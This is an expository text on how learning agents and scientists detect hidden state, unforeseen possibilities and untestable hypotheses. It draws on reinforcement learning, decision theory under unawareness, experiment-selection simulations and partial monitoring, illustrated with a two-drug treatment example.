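Suppose the agent has a single state for patients returning after a course of A. A second course of A works 75% of the time for patients whom the first course cured and 37.5% of the time for the others. With about 50 patients who receive A again, the agent has an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If it does, it splits the state and can then learn to repeat A after a cure and switch to B after a failure.

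Chrisman's earlier method added memory to improve predictions of what the agent would observe. McCallum's method splits a state only if that improves predictions of reward, so it ignores, for example, a past event that predicts only the color of the next waiting room. It still makes some splits that don't affect the choice. In the hardy-and-frail world, the first result predicts the second, so the agent would split the state although neither drug works better than the other in either half. The method can also miss distinctions that matter, because it looks back one step at a time. If the right drug depends on whether two earlier results match, neither result predicts reward by itself and the agent has no reason to split. McCallum later developed methods that compare longer stretches of history.

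In 2024, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues proposed a signal, the *lambda discrepancy*, that doesn't require separate averages for each possible past. A learning agent can estimate the future reward from a situation by averaging the total rewards that followed it, or by adding the immediate reward to its estimate for the next situation. The second method is reliable only if the next observation includes everything relevant. A standard family of algorithms blends the two methods using a setting called lambda, which runs from 0 (only the second method) to 1 (only the first). The lambda discrepancy is the difference between the estimates at two values of lambda.

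Suppose the doctor always gives A, and her file for a returning patient omits the first result. When she counts actual outcomes, she finds that 75% of the patients A cured the first time are cured again. With the shortcut, she estimates their chance of a second cure as 60%, the average for all returning patients. For patients A failed to cure the first time, counting gives 37.5% and the shortcut again gives 60%. In the uniform world, both methods would give 60% for both groups.

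Allen and colleagues proved that the discrepancy is always zero when the observations are complete and almost always nonzero in a broad class of problems with incomplete observations. They also trained agents to develop memories that reduce it. But the discrepancy can be too small to notice. If the doctor chooses the second drug by tossing a coin, both types have a 60% chance of a second cure, so the discrepancy is exactly zero in the split world. If she chooses A 51% of the time, the discrepancy after a first cure is 0.003, and she would need about 200,000 patients to detect it. McCallum's method would still work here because it keeps separate averages for the two drugs. Neither method helps when all that matters is whether two earlier results match. As long as the agent doesn't remember those results, both ways of estimating reward give the same answer.

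### Same screen, same action, different result

Researchers can also look for a missing distinction by comparing pairs of situations that look identical. If the same action has different results in the two, the cause is either chance or something unseen. *The GUI Is Not the State* uses such pairs to examine programs that help software agents plan by predicting the next screen from the current screen and an action. Suppose an agent moves a file into a folder and then returns to the home screen. The screen looks the same as it would if the agent had never moved the file, so a program given only that screen can't correctly predict what the folder will contain.

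The preprint introduces StateAliasBench, a benchmark of 800 pairs produced from 25 templates in real Android apps. Both members of a pair have the same screen and the same next action, but the action leads to different results because something not shown on the screen differs. This hidden difference may be where an object is stored, what is on the clipboard, the order of a list or the time left on a timer. The researchers check that the screens still match after each program has processed them, so that tiny visual differences can't reveal the answer. A program that receives only the screen and the action therefore has the same input for both members, and if it always gives the same answer to the same input, it must get at least one of them wrong.

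Giving the programs the correct hidden state removed most of their failures, but giving them the whole interaction history removed only a limited part. The preprint proves that a program's excess error is the sum of the error due to information missing from its input and the error due to its failure to use the information it has. The full history leaves no information missing, so the remaining failures must come from how the programs used the history, much as Gogleva and colleagues' models failed to use the decisive experiments in their own records.

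The success with the correct state is harder to interpret, because the researchers' software told the program what was on the clipboard and also worked out what that implied for the action, in a form the program could use. Some of the improvement may come from having this step done for it. The researchers also trained a small language model to infer the hidden state from the history, and they report that this improved the predictions, as well as the performance of two phone-using agents that relied on them.

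The benchmark can't reveal a hidden difference that nobody has thought of, because its designers chose which differences to create. An agent could instead search its own record for matching pairs. If results never vary by chance, a single matching pair with different results proves that the description is incomplete. With the two drugs, though, comparing different patients doesn't help. When two patients with identical files both receive A, exactly one is cured in 48% of pairs, in both the uniform and split worlds. The doctor has to compare two treatments of the same patient, where results differ in 30% of cases in the split world and 48% in the uniform one. In any setting, the agent must also have taken an action that exposes the difference, such as pasting on two phones with different clipboards.

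### Random experiments and theory-led ones

A doctor who believes in the uniform world expects to learn nothing special from treating the same patient twice. More generally, an agent that uses its current theories to choose experiments may never run the one that would reveal what those theories leave out. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman used simulations in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* to test whether scientists would learn more by choosing experiments at random.

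Their simulated world consists of 2, 10 or 30 clusters of observations, spread over 20 to 100 measurable dimensions. A relationship that holds in one cluster may fail in another, as with different types of patients. In each experiment, a simulated scientist fixes the value of one dimension and records all or half of the others. Its theory is a small neural network trained to compress each observation into a few numbers and reconstruct the original from them. The scientists work in groups and share data or theories.

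Dubova and colleagues compared random choice with six other strategies. Scientists seeking confirmation experimented near observations that their theory explained well, and those seeking falsification experimented near ones it explained badly. Others looked for disagreement between their theory and a colleague's, either as their only criterion or combined with confirmation or falsification. Those seeking novelty chose experiments far from everything they had seen. Scientists using any of the six strategies started with ten random observations and kept choosing a tenth of their experiments at random.

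The main experiment had 9,060 simulations. Dubova and colleagues measured each theory's error twice, first on the data its group had collected and then on representative samples from the whole world. The differences from random choice, in the model's own units of error, were:

| Strategy | Error on the group's own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | −431 | +720 |
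| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement and falsification | −282 | +582 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

One of the strategies that seemed to work best on the scientists' own data worked worst in the world as a whole. Theory-led scientists collected a narrower range of observations, which were easier to explain. Like the players who avoided every spotted bee, they thought they were doing well because they seldom met the cases their theories got wrong. Novelty seekers collected varied data, but too much of it was unusual.

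Dubova and colleagues considered whether this was ordinary overfitting, in which a theory fits its own data too closely and so predicts new data badly. They found that groups with lower error on their own data also tended to have lower error on the world as a whole. Success on the available data was therefore a useful sign of overall accuracy among groups using the same strategy. It was misleading only for comparing strategies, because each strategy produced different data.

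They also tested two situations in which random choice might lose its advantage. They expected novelty seeking to do better at the beginning, when the scientists had few observations. In 4,191 simulations it didn't, and random choice was clearly ahead once a group had collected 40 to 60 observations. In another 8,906 simulations, each scientist began with a theory trained on 10, 50 or 100 random observations. A better starting theory made no significant difference to how the strategies compared.

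The journal *Collective Intelligence* published the study in February 2026 with a more cautious subtitle, phrased as a question about whether random choice can lead to better theories. Dubova says in the Santa Fe Institute's news article about the publication, *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

The scoring favors random choice because a theory does well if it is accurate on average over representative observations, and random experiments supply roughly that kind of data. An agent that cares about a rare but dangerous type needs a different score. In the earlier example of a type found in one patient in a thousand, looking closely at treatment failures raises the share of such patients sevenfold. That strategy is much closer to falsification than to random choice. Dubova and colleagues also acknowledge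 that they tested every scientist on the whole world, which penalizes a group whose members specialize.

The theory-led strategies were also weak versions of what scientists do. A simulated scientist looking for disagreement picked an earlier observation on which two theories differed and experimented near it, controlling only one dimension. It didn't calculate which experiment would best separate the theories. Even a perfect calculation might not have helped much, because every theory in the simulation was a rough summary that couldn't be exactly right, and the guarantees for methods such as EC2 assume that the true hypothesis is among the candidates.

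A follow-up study addressed the objection that clusters and neural networks don't resemble real science. In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023), Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, used four established models of human thinking as the truth to discover. The models covered sorting objects, choosing between gambles, naming the color of a printed word and switching between tasks. The simulated scientist fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for choices. Each of the 400 simulations had 50 rounds of ten experiments.

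Choosing experiments on which two models disagreed did worse than random choice on all four problems, and raised the error by 37% in task switching. Falsification did worse than random choice on three problems but lowered the error by about 2% on the gambles. Novelty seeking matched random choice on all four, so its disadvantage in the original study doesn't seem to be general.

Musslick and colleagues attribute the success of random choice to its more varied data, but their results support this only in part. Testing where the model's predictions were most uncertain also produced much less varied data than random choice, yet it did about as well on three of the four problems. On the gambles, falsification produced less varied data than random choice but a better model. Musslick and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.51 between variety and error, but a positive correlation means that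 more varied data went with larger errors. This correlation probably reflects differences between the four problems, since those with more varied outcomes also had larger errors under every strategy.

Neither study required a scientist to discover a variable that wasn't on the list of things to vary or measure. In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2022) points out that a researcher has to define a space of experiments before sampling from it, and that the definition already contains a theory about what matters. She also doubts that people can choose at random without unconscious hunches guiding them. Dubova replied in the comments that perfectly theory-neutral experiments are probably impossible, but that perfect falsification may be too. She and her co-authors had expected falsification and tests between rival theories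 to work best, she wrote, but they had found no setting in which a theory-guided strategy beat random choice.

Random sampling is easier to defend when a field already agrees on the space to sample from. Another commenter on Hullman's post recalled a dispute in economics over whether people play games as Nash equilibrium predicts. Supporters and opponents each kept finding support for their own view because they picked games that suited it, so some researchers proposed testing the theory on randomly selected games. Hullman gives a similar example from research on overconfidence. Researchers could ask which of two cities lies further south, drawing the pairs at random from all the large cities in the world rather than choosing trick pairs such as Rome and New York.

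Choosing experiments at random also works only if most experiments are informative. In Dubova and colleagues' world, every experiment reveals many measurements at once, so a scientist learns something whichever experiment it runs. In the earlier ten-stage treatment, where only one sequence in about a million works, random choice would usually find nothing in any realistic number of trials. A theory that narrowed the choice at each stage from four options to two would leave only 1,024 sequences.

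The doctor with two drugs has few possible experiments, and choosing among them at random would work if they included the right one. Suppose a tenth of the experiments on her list consist of giving A to the same patient twice. She would need to draw about 420 experiments to get the 42 repeated treatments that bring the average odds to 20 to 1. But someone must first have put repeated treatment on the list, and she must compare the results patient by patient instead of adding them to the totals for each drug.

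## How much to spend looking for the unforeseen

A doctor who has never thought of patient types may still suspect that she is missing something. She could give some patients the same drug twice, try experiments at random, or spend an afternoon reading about how the drugs work. Each of these uses time or patients that she could use for something else, so she has to judge whether looking is worthwhile without being able to say what she might find.

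### What the usual calculation leaves out

A doctor who considers only the uniform world would keep believing in it whatever a test showed, so she always calculates the value of information as zero. An observer who gave the split world a 10% probability would, without further evidence, skip the laboratory test for type and expect 60 cures per hundred patients. Knowing the true world, and so when to test, would raise this to 62.5 on average. Finding out is therefore worth 2.5 cures per hundred patients, which the doctor can't calculate because she doesn't consider the split world.

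Grant and Quiggin (2006), in *Learning and Discovery*, observe that economists have a well-developed theory of learning but no matching theory of discovery. In one of their examples, a researcher fires a beam of electrons at a thin sheet of metal. He expects the electrons either to pass through, which would support his model of the atom, or to stop in the metal, which would settle nothing. He can calculate the experiment's value from these two outcomes. But the beam may also make the metal give off gamma rays, which could lead him to a new theory of matter. He hasn't considered this possibility, so his calculation leaves it out. If no gamma rays appear, he doesn't find out that they were possible.

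An agent can also make a discovery without new data. Grant and Quiggin describe an econometrician who explains economic growth with three variables and notices that Hong Kong does much better than the model predicts. The econometrician therefore fits a new model, which includes openness to trade, to the same data.

Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, defines the value of becoming aware of a possibility separately from the value of information. Suppose wet and dry summers are equally likely, and a farmer who has never thought of dry ones prepares only for rain. He earns 2 in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, or 1 on average. A farmer aware of both can choose a compromise that earns, say, 1.6 either way, and one who also has a perfect forecast earns 2. Awareness is then worth 0.6 and the forecast another 0.4. Quiggin proves that the two values always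 add up to the same total, however good the compromise is.

In the two-drug example, awareness alone has no value. A doctor who has thought of types but can't test for them still cures 60% of patients, and the whole gain of 30 cures per hundred comes from the test. Like the observer's calculation, Quiggin's needs a complete list of the possible states, so an agent can't use it to decide how hard to look for a state it hasn't thought of. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can even harm such an agent when the agent misunderstands what its own changing awareness reveals.

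### Unawareness and "something else"

Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it a low probability. A doctor who assigns the split world a 1% probability and gives each patient drug A twice needs about 107 patients, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor. If she were unaware of the split world, she would never reach those odds, because she would have no hypothesis for the evidence to support.

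An agent may also believe that there are relevant possibilities it hasn't thought of. Grant and Quiggin argue that this belief can't be knowledge in the strict logical sense, because the agent can't rule out that it has thought of everything relevant. The agent can still have good reasons for the belief, such as a history of surprises.

One way to express it is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something else", to the list. The doctor might give the uniform world 95% and "something else" 5%. She will have trouble updating these numbers, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the record under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't predict anything in particular.

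She could assume that under "something else" every possible number of double cures is equally likely. If 45 of 100 patients were cured twice, rather than the 36 expected in the uniform world, the evidence would still slightly favor the uniform world, by a factor of about 1.5. If 450 of 1,000 were cured twice, it would favor "something else" by about a million to one. So she can eventually learn from a catch-all that her list is incomplete, but this takes more data than it would with a specific rival, and the catch-all doesn't help her choose which drug to prescribe.

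### Beliefs after a discovery

Suppose the doctor has considered one other explanation for the extra double cures, which is that a first success with drug A makes a second more likely in any patient. Her record favors this carry-over explanation over the uniform world by 20 to 1. A colleague then suggests that patients might be of different types. She has to assign the new hypothesis some probability and reduce the probability of the others, but Bayes' rule doesn't specify how.

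Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that she take probability from her old hypotheses in proportion to what each one had, which keeps the ratios between them the same. If she finds types exactly as plausible as carry-over, her odds for types, carry-over and the uniform world become 20 to 20 to 1. Carry-over falls from 95% to 49% and the uniform world from 5% to 2%, but carry-over is still 20 times as likely. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because a discovery adds possibilities and takes probability from the existing ones, whereas ordinary learning removes possibilities and shares out their probability among the rest. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get.

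Karni and Vierø apply the same idea to discoveries of new actions, consequences, and links between the two. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but assigned no probability to a link between them.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that rationality always requires the rule, though they accept that it looks right in simple cases. For example, someone who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and then realizes that it might be a drama, has no obvious reason to change that ratio.

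Discovering a new possibility can change how well an old hypothesis explains the evidence, and keeping the old odds is then a mistake. Suppose a patient has a rash and a fever, and the doctor considers an infection and a drug reaction equally likely before taking the fever into account. She believes that 90% of such infections cause fever but only 10% of drug reactions do, so she favors infection by 9 to 1. She then learns of another kind of drug reaction, which makes up half of all drug reactions and causes fever in 90% of cases. That raises the share of drug reactions that cause fever to 50%, so the odds for infection should fall to 1.8 to 1.

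A defender of the rule could reply that the doctor has learned a medical fact as well as a new concept, and that only the fact changes the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson think the two are hard to separate. They argue that a discovery replaces the agent's whole set of possibilities and can change how it understands the old ones, so there is no general way to tell which beliefs should stay fixed. They also note that the rule's defenders prove it only for restricted kinds of discovery. The rule seems safest when the new hypothesis is a separate rival, as patient types are to carry-over, and least safe when it is a new variety of a hypothesis already on the list.

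### Searching for actions nobody has thought of

Reverse Bayesianism applies after the discovery. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies the search that comes before it. The agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards, but it starts out aware of only some of the available actions. It also has an *explore* action, which stands for whatever might bring a new action to mind, such as thinking, reading or trying random movements. For the doctor, the missing action might be to find out a patient's type and match the drug to it.

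The *discovery probability* is the chance that the next try at exploring reveals a new action, if there is one to find and all earlier tries have failed. How it changes from one try to the next depends on the kind of search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone has a better chance with each try, because fewer places are left. Someone who picks at random from a fixed list of movements has the same chance every time. For a mathematician looking for a proof, the chance may shrink as the promising ideas run out.

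Halpern and colleagues prove that, as long as no single try is certain to succeed, whether the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on the sum of these probabilities. It can if the probabilities for a single missing action add up to infinity, and otherwise it can't. If dₜ is the probability on try t, the chance that the first n tries all fail is

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) ⋯ (1 − dₙ) ≤ e^−(d₁ + d₂ + ⋯ + dₙ)

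If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so a long enough search almost certainly succeeds. If the sum is finite, the product stays above some positive number, so a search can fail however long it lasts, even when the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it would bring.

| Chance of discovery on try t | Still nothing after 1 try | After 9 tries | After 99 tries | In the long run |
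|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 95% | 63% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 75% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

If the chance of discovery on try t is 1/(t + 1), the probability that n tries all fail is ½ × ⅔ × ⋯ × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). Discovery is certain in the long run, but a few searches take so long that the average number of tries is infinite. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², half of all searches never succeed. Nine tries are enough in 45% of searches, and continuing forever would succeed in only another 5% of them.

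These probabilities assume that a missing action exists. Suppose the chance of finding it on try t is 1/(t + 1) if it exists, but the agent starts with even odds that it doesn't. Each failure makes the agent more doubtful, and its overall chance of success on try t is 1/(t + 1)². The agent therefore can't tell from its failures whether no such action exists or the search is too weak to find it. Giving up loses nothing if the action doesn't exist, but may lose a great deal if it does.

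Halpern and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm that explores in each state until the discovery probabilities add up to a chosen total. To keep the probability of missing an action in a single state below 1%, the total has to be about 4.6. If the probability of discovery on try t is 1/(t + 1), reaching that total takes about 150 tries. If the probabilities shrank more quickly, so that they summed to only ln(1 + ln n) after n tries, it would take about 10⁴³ tries.

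To use this method, the agent needs to know the discovery probabilities, and it may also need to know how many actions are missing. In a longer version of the paper, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) consider a case where the chance of finding one on try t is 1/(t + j) when j actions are missing. An agent that knows at most ten are missing can be 99% sure of finding one, if any exist, within 990 tries. An agent with no upper limit can't draw the same conclusion from 990 failures, because there might be 8,910 missing actions, and a search of that length would then fail 90% of the time. Halpern, Rong and Saxena regard such cases as unusual, because having more actions to find normally makes it easier to find one.

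A more serious limitation for someone deciding how much to search is that the theorem concerns average reward over an unlimited future, where the losses from any finite search average out to zero. A doctor who will treat a thousand patients with these drugs can't ignore the losses from 150 tries.

### Arriving somewhere new by accident

An agent may also come across new situations without looking for them. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), studies an agent that sometimes lands in a state it didn't know existed. The agent first estimates the reward to expect from that state as the average of its estimates for the states it already knows, then improves the estimate with experience. They prove that the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode shrinks toward zero.

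The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that, with high probability, unknown states are worth no more than the average known state, which makes the starting estimate a cautious upper limit. The second is that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to any other state. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps each and a 5% allowance for failure, that minimum is about 0.4%, so the agent almost certainly encounters every state within the first 100 episodes, whatever it does.

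With that assumption, the agent doesn't need to decide how much to explore. But the assumption would not hold in the earlier ten-stage treatment, where random choices almost never lead to the right sequence. The agent must also recognize that a new state is new. The doctor, for example, meets patients of both types every day but records them all as the same type.

### Putting a value on surprise

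Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, a preprint on how agents revise their causal beliefs, propose a rule that weighs the chance of a discovery against what the agent would lose by seeking it. One of their examples is a tribe that performs a ritual every morning in the self-confirming belief that the sun won't rise otherwise. Its members are certain of this, so by the usual calculation they would lose something and gain nothing by skipping a day.

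Under the new rule, an agent admits that an action might have a result that none of its hypotheses can explain. If x is its estimate of the chance of this, then

value of an action = (1 − x) × ordinary expected value + x × v

where v is the agent's guess about how well off it would be, now and in the future, after such a discovery. This is a total and not a bonus on top of the ordinary value.

Suppose a safe option is always worth 1, while an exploratory option is worth v if it leads to a surprise, which has probability x, and 0.8 otherwise. If v is 5, exploring has the higher expected value when 0.8(1 − x) + 5x is more than 1, which happens when x is above about 4.8%. If v is 2, x has to be above about 16.7%. In general, the threshold is (s − e)/(v − e), where s is the value of the safe option and e is the value of the exploratory option without a surprise.

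The discovery probabilities above show how long an agent might keep exploring. When v = 5 and the agent judges each try separately, exploring is worthwhile for 19 tries if x falls as 1/(t + 1), and the twentieth makes no difference. If x falls as 1/(t + 1)², the agent should stop after three. With v = 2, these numbers drop to four and one. The full rule is more complicated, because the ordinary value of each option includes the chance of making discoveries later.

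An agent has less reason to explore when its safe option is already good. If the safe option were worth 3 instead of 1, even with v = 5 the agent would need a 52% chance of a surprise to justify exploring. This may be reasonable, since it has more to lose. But a false belief can also make the safe option look better than it is. The tribe's confidence in its ritual, for example, would discourage it from ever skipping a morning. The agent also has to guess x and v, because the rule provides no way to choose them.

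### Where the two numbers could come from

An agent could estimate x from its past studies. If 6 of a clinic's last 200 exploratory studies turned up something nobody could explain, x is about 3%. This assumes future studies will resemble past ones, but the easy discoveries may already have been made. The estimate also leaves out surprises nobody noticed. The researcher with the electron beam would record an uneventful experiment as finding nothing, even if gamma rays had been possible.

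Past discoveries are an even less reliable guide to v, because a few of them may account for most of the benefit. Suppose nine discoveries each left the clinic in a position worth 2 and a tenth left it in a position worth 32. The average is 5, so exploring is worthwhile when x exceeds 4.8%. Without the tenth discovery, the average is 2 and the threshold rises to 16.7%. The decision can therefore depend on whether the clinic made one unusually valuable discovery in the period it reviews.

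Statisticians can estimate the chance of seeing something new more precisely with the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Suppose a doctor examines 1,000 treatment failures and finds 30 causes that each occur only once. The estimated chance that the next failure has a cause she hasn't seen is then about 3%. This is because if she removed one of the 1,000 cases at random, there would be a 3% chance of picking one of those 30, whose causes don't appear in the other 999.

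The estimate doesn't require a list of the unseen causes or any idea of how many there are. It assumes that the cases are independent draws from an unchanging population, and that the doctor can tell when two cases are of different kinds. It therefore can't detect patient types that she doesn't already distinguish. If she puts all her patients into a single category, no category contains just one case, and the estimated chance of finding a new kind is zero. The estimate also doesn't measure how much a new kind would matter.

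In a 2006 book, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, including some that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, supposed that particles from every part of a parent's body come together to form the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, especially to fundamental theories about things nobody can observe directly.

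This argument assumes that today's scientists are no better at thinking of alternatives than earlier ones. Michael Devitt replies that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that most of the scientific work ever done is recent, and that the best theories have been stable throughout this period. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists less willing to pursue unusual ideas. If he is right, x should be above zero even for theories with an excellent record, but his cases don't provide a figure for it, because he chose them to show that the failure happens rather than drawing them at random from the history of science.

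Other critics argue that new theories usually keep the parts of old ones that made successful predictions, so scientists can keep relying on those predictions even if they are missing an alternative. If so, an agent would have reason to expect little benefit from a discovery and to set v low. But a discovery can change what an agent should do even if the old predictions remain correct. If the doctor learned about types, her old prediction of each drug's overall cure rate would still hold, but she would have a reason to match the drug to the type.

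## What to do when no available test separates the hypotheses

An agent may know which hypotheses it has to choose between but have no test that can separate them. For example, in 7 of the 60 simulated organisms that Gogleva and colleagues gave to language models, a false explanation would have fitted the results of every available experiment. Further experiments would waste the agent's budget in such cases, so it has to recognize the situation and do something else.

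If the agent has a finite list of hypotheses and tests, it can check whether the tests can separate the hypotheses before it runs any. For each pair of hypotheses that call for different actions, it looks for a test that separates them. If any such pair has no separating test, no combination of the tests is guaranteed to settle the choice. A long run of unhelpful results is weaker evidence that no test separates the hypotheses, because a test may separate them only slightly.

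### Signals instead of losses

Many agents never see how well they did. For example, a mail filter that deletes a message doesn't learn whether the user wanted it. Computer scientists study this as *partial monitoring*. In each round, the agent picks an action and the world produces an outcome. The agent knows in advance the loss and the signal for each combination of action and outcome, but it sees only the signal. Its regret after n rounds is its total loss minus the total loss from repeating the best single action against the same outcomes.

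Three mail filters show how much the signals matter:

| Filter | Action | Loss if spam | Loss if legitimate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees labels on opened mail | Deliver unopened | 1 | 0 | None |
| | Open and inspect | 0 | 1 | True label |
| Pays for every label | Treat as spam | 0 | 1 | None |
| | Treat as legitimate | 1 | 0 | None |
| | Ask for the label | 1 | 1 | True label |
| Never sees a label | Treat as spam | 0 | 1 | None |
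| | Treat as legitimate | 1 | 0 | None |

The first two tables come from *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011). The paper describes the first as a choice facing an orchard, which can sell an apple untasted or taste it and lose the sale.

An agent's ability to learn depends on whether its signals let it estimate the difference between two actions' average losses. A problem is *globally observable* if the agent can do this for every pair of actions, using signals from any action. *Local observability* is stricter. Two actions are neighbors if the best choice can switch directly from one to the other as the mix of outcomes changes. The agent must be able to compare any two neighbors using only their own signals and those of any action that is equally good wherever the two tie.

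*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) proves that these conditions sort all problems with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes. The regret in the table is the smallest that any method can guarantee, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Regret over n rounds | For n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
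| Easy | Locally observable | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | n | 1,000,000 |

No finite problem falls between these classes. The proof covers every finite table if the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. For arbitrary sequences of outcomes, it excludes tables with duplicate actions or actions that are never better than tied for best. Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári proved the result for those tables in 2019.

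The filter that receives labels for opened mail has an easy problem because opening is one of the two actions it must compare. If the average losses of opening and delivering differ by d, the filter needs roughly 1/d² openings to determine which is better. Each unnecessary opening adds only d to the loss, so learning adds about 1/d in total. If d is below 1/√n, choosing the worse action for all n messages adds less than √n. The worst-case added loss is therefore about √n.

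The filter that asks for labels has a hard problem. If it treats every message the same way and picks the better of the two treatments, it is wrong at most half the time, so it loses at most 0.5 per message on average. Asking for a label always loses 1, so each label adds at least 0.5 to the filter's regret, however close the two treatments are. With m labels, the filter can estimate the share of spam to within about 1/√m, so a wrong choice afterward may add about n/√m to its regret over n messages. The two sources of regret balance when m is about n^(2/3), or about 10,000 labels for a million messages.

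The spam filter that never receives labels has a hopeless problem. If it tosses a coin for each message, it is wrong about half the time. If every message was spam, or none was, one fixed action would have made no mistakes, so the filter's regret over n messages is n/2. By the two-world bound, no rule can guarantee less.

A problem can also be hopeless when the signals look informative. This table is a shortened version of an example by Bartók and colleagues:

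| | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from action 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Loss from action 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Signal after either action | "X" | "not X" | "not X" |

After every round, the agent knows which action would have been better, since action 1 is better for X and action 2 for the others. It still can't learn which action is better on average, because the signals show how often each action is better but not by how much. Suppose X occurs 45% of the time. If the rest are all Y, action 1 has the lower average loss (3.20 against 3.80), but if they are all Z, action 2 does (3.25 against 3.75).

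An agent that sees its own loss always has a locally observable problem. The seller who settled on a price of 5 could see her revenue, so she only had to try another price. Bartók and colleagues also analyze a seller who wants to minimize a loss she can't always see. After a sale, her loss is the gap between the price and the most the customer would have paid, which she never learns. A lost sale has a fixed cost. Suppose she wants to compare prices of 1 and 3. Customers willing to pay at most 1 and customers willing to pay at most 2 all buy at 1 and refuse at 3, but she loses more by charging the second group only 1. Her problem is hard because she has to charge 2 to tell the groups apart, even if 2 is a poor price.

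### Agents that check their own models

The filters' tables are given in advance, but a scientist usually has to propose a model first and then check whether the available experiments could determine its unknown quantities. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, describes an agent that makes this check when it stops improving. A language model proposes hypotheses and experiments, and an ordinary program does the checking.

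The program calculates how much each predicted observation would change if each unknown quantity changed slightly. If some combined change leaves every prediction the same, the data can't determine that combination. The program then asks whether any experiment of the same kind could. It reports one of three results:

- The data are sufficient, and the agent should keep looking for a better model.
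- A different experiment of the same kind would help.
- No experiment of this kind would help.

A drug taken as a pill is one example. Its concentration in the blood depends on the ratio of the share of the dose that the body absorbs to the volume the drug spreads through, so absorption of 60% with a volume of 30 litres gives the same readings as 30% with 15 litres. Taking blood samples four times as often, or for three days instead of one, doesn't separate these cases, but injecting the drug into a vein does, because the whole dose then reaches the blood.

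Whether the difference matters depends on what the doctor plans to do. If she will prescribe only pills, the ratio is enough to choose a dose. If she switches the patient to injections, the smaller volume means twice the initial concentration, so a dose that is safe with the larger volume might be dangerous with the smaller one. The program checks only whether experiments can determine the model's quantities, so the agent must work out whether its decision depends on them.

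The third result is a proof only if the program makes two checks. Using a formula for the model's predictions, with the experiment's settings left as variables, it must show algebraically that the combined change has exactly zero effect for every setting. It must also check that the number of combinations the experiments can determine is the same for nearby values of the unknowns. Without this second check, the result can be wrong. Suppose an experiment with setting x measures b³x², and b is zero. A tiny change in b has no effect to a first approximation, whatever x is, yet a single measurement reveals b, because b³x² is different for every value of b. Shetty and Braga-Neto's program wrongly reported that no experiment could determine b in this case until they added the second check.

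Without a formula, the program tries a sample of experiments. If it finds no useful one, that is evidence, but not proof, that none exists. In one test of this method, the measured effect fell just below the cutoff on one computer and just above it on another. Even a proof that no useful experiment exists applies only to the agent's current model and the kind of experiment the agent has defined. If the model leaves out a relevant process, an experiment that looks useless might reveal that process.

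On a standard set of equation-finding problems, the program found that the planned experiments were sufficient for 60 of 62 systems. One of the other two needed an additional starting condition, and no permitted experiment would work for the other, an electrical circuit. The program also found two simulated worlds in a physics benchmark where explanations are graded on a distinction that no permitted experiment can reveal. All 15 models that predicted motion accurately in those worlds failed the grading of their explanations, compared with 5 of 9 in the other worlds. There is less evidence that an agent can act on such a check. In a live demonstration with two possible next steps, the language model chose the useful one in three of five calls.

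### The price of a new source of evidence

An agent that needs a different kind of evidence, such as an injection study or an outside audit, has to decide how much reward to give up for it. Suppose two worlds are equally likely given the record, and the agent will act for T periods, losing r in each period if it chooses the action for the wrong world. Without further evidence, it chooses wrongly with probability one half, so its expected loss is Tr/2. A perfect check removes this loss, so it is worth making if it takes less than Tr/2 in reward. With T = 1,000 and r = 0.3, the limit is 150.

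If the record does provide some evidence, the check is worth less. Huang gives the limit as

highest price = (Tr/2) × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any set of records. The formula follows from a standard result that the best guess between two equally likely worlds is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. If TV is 0.4, the agent guesses wrong 30% of the time and should pay at most 90.

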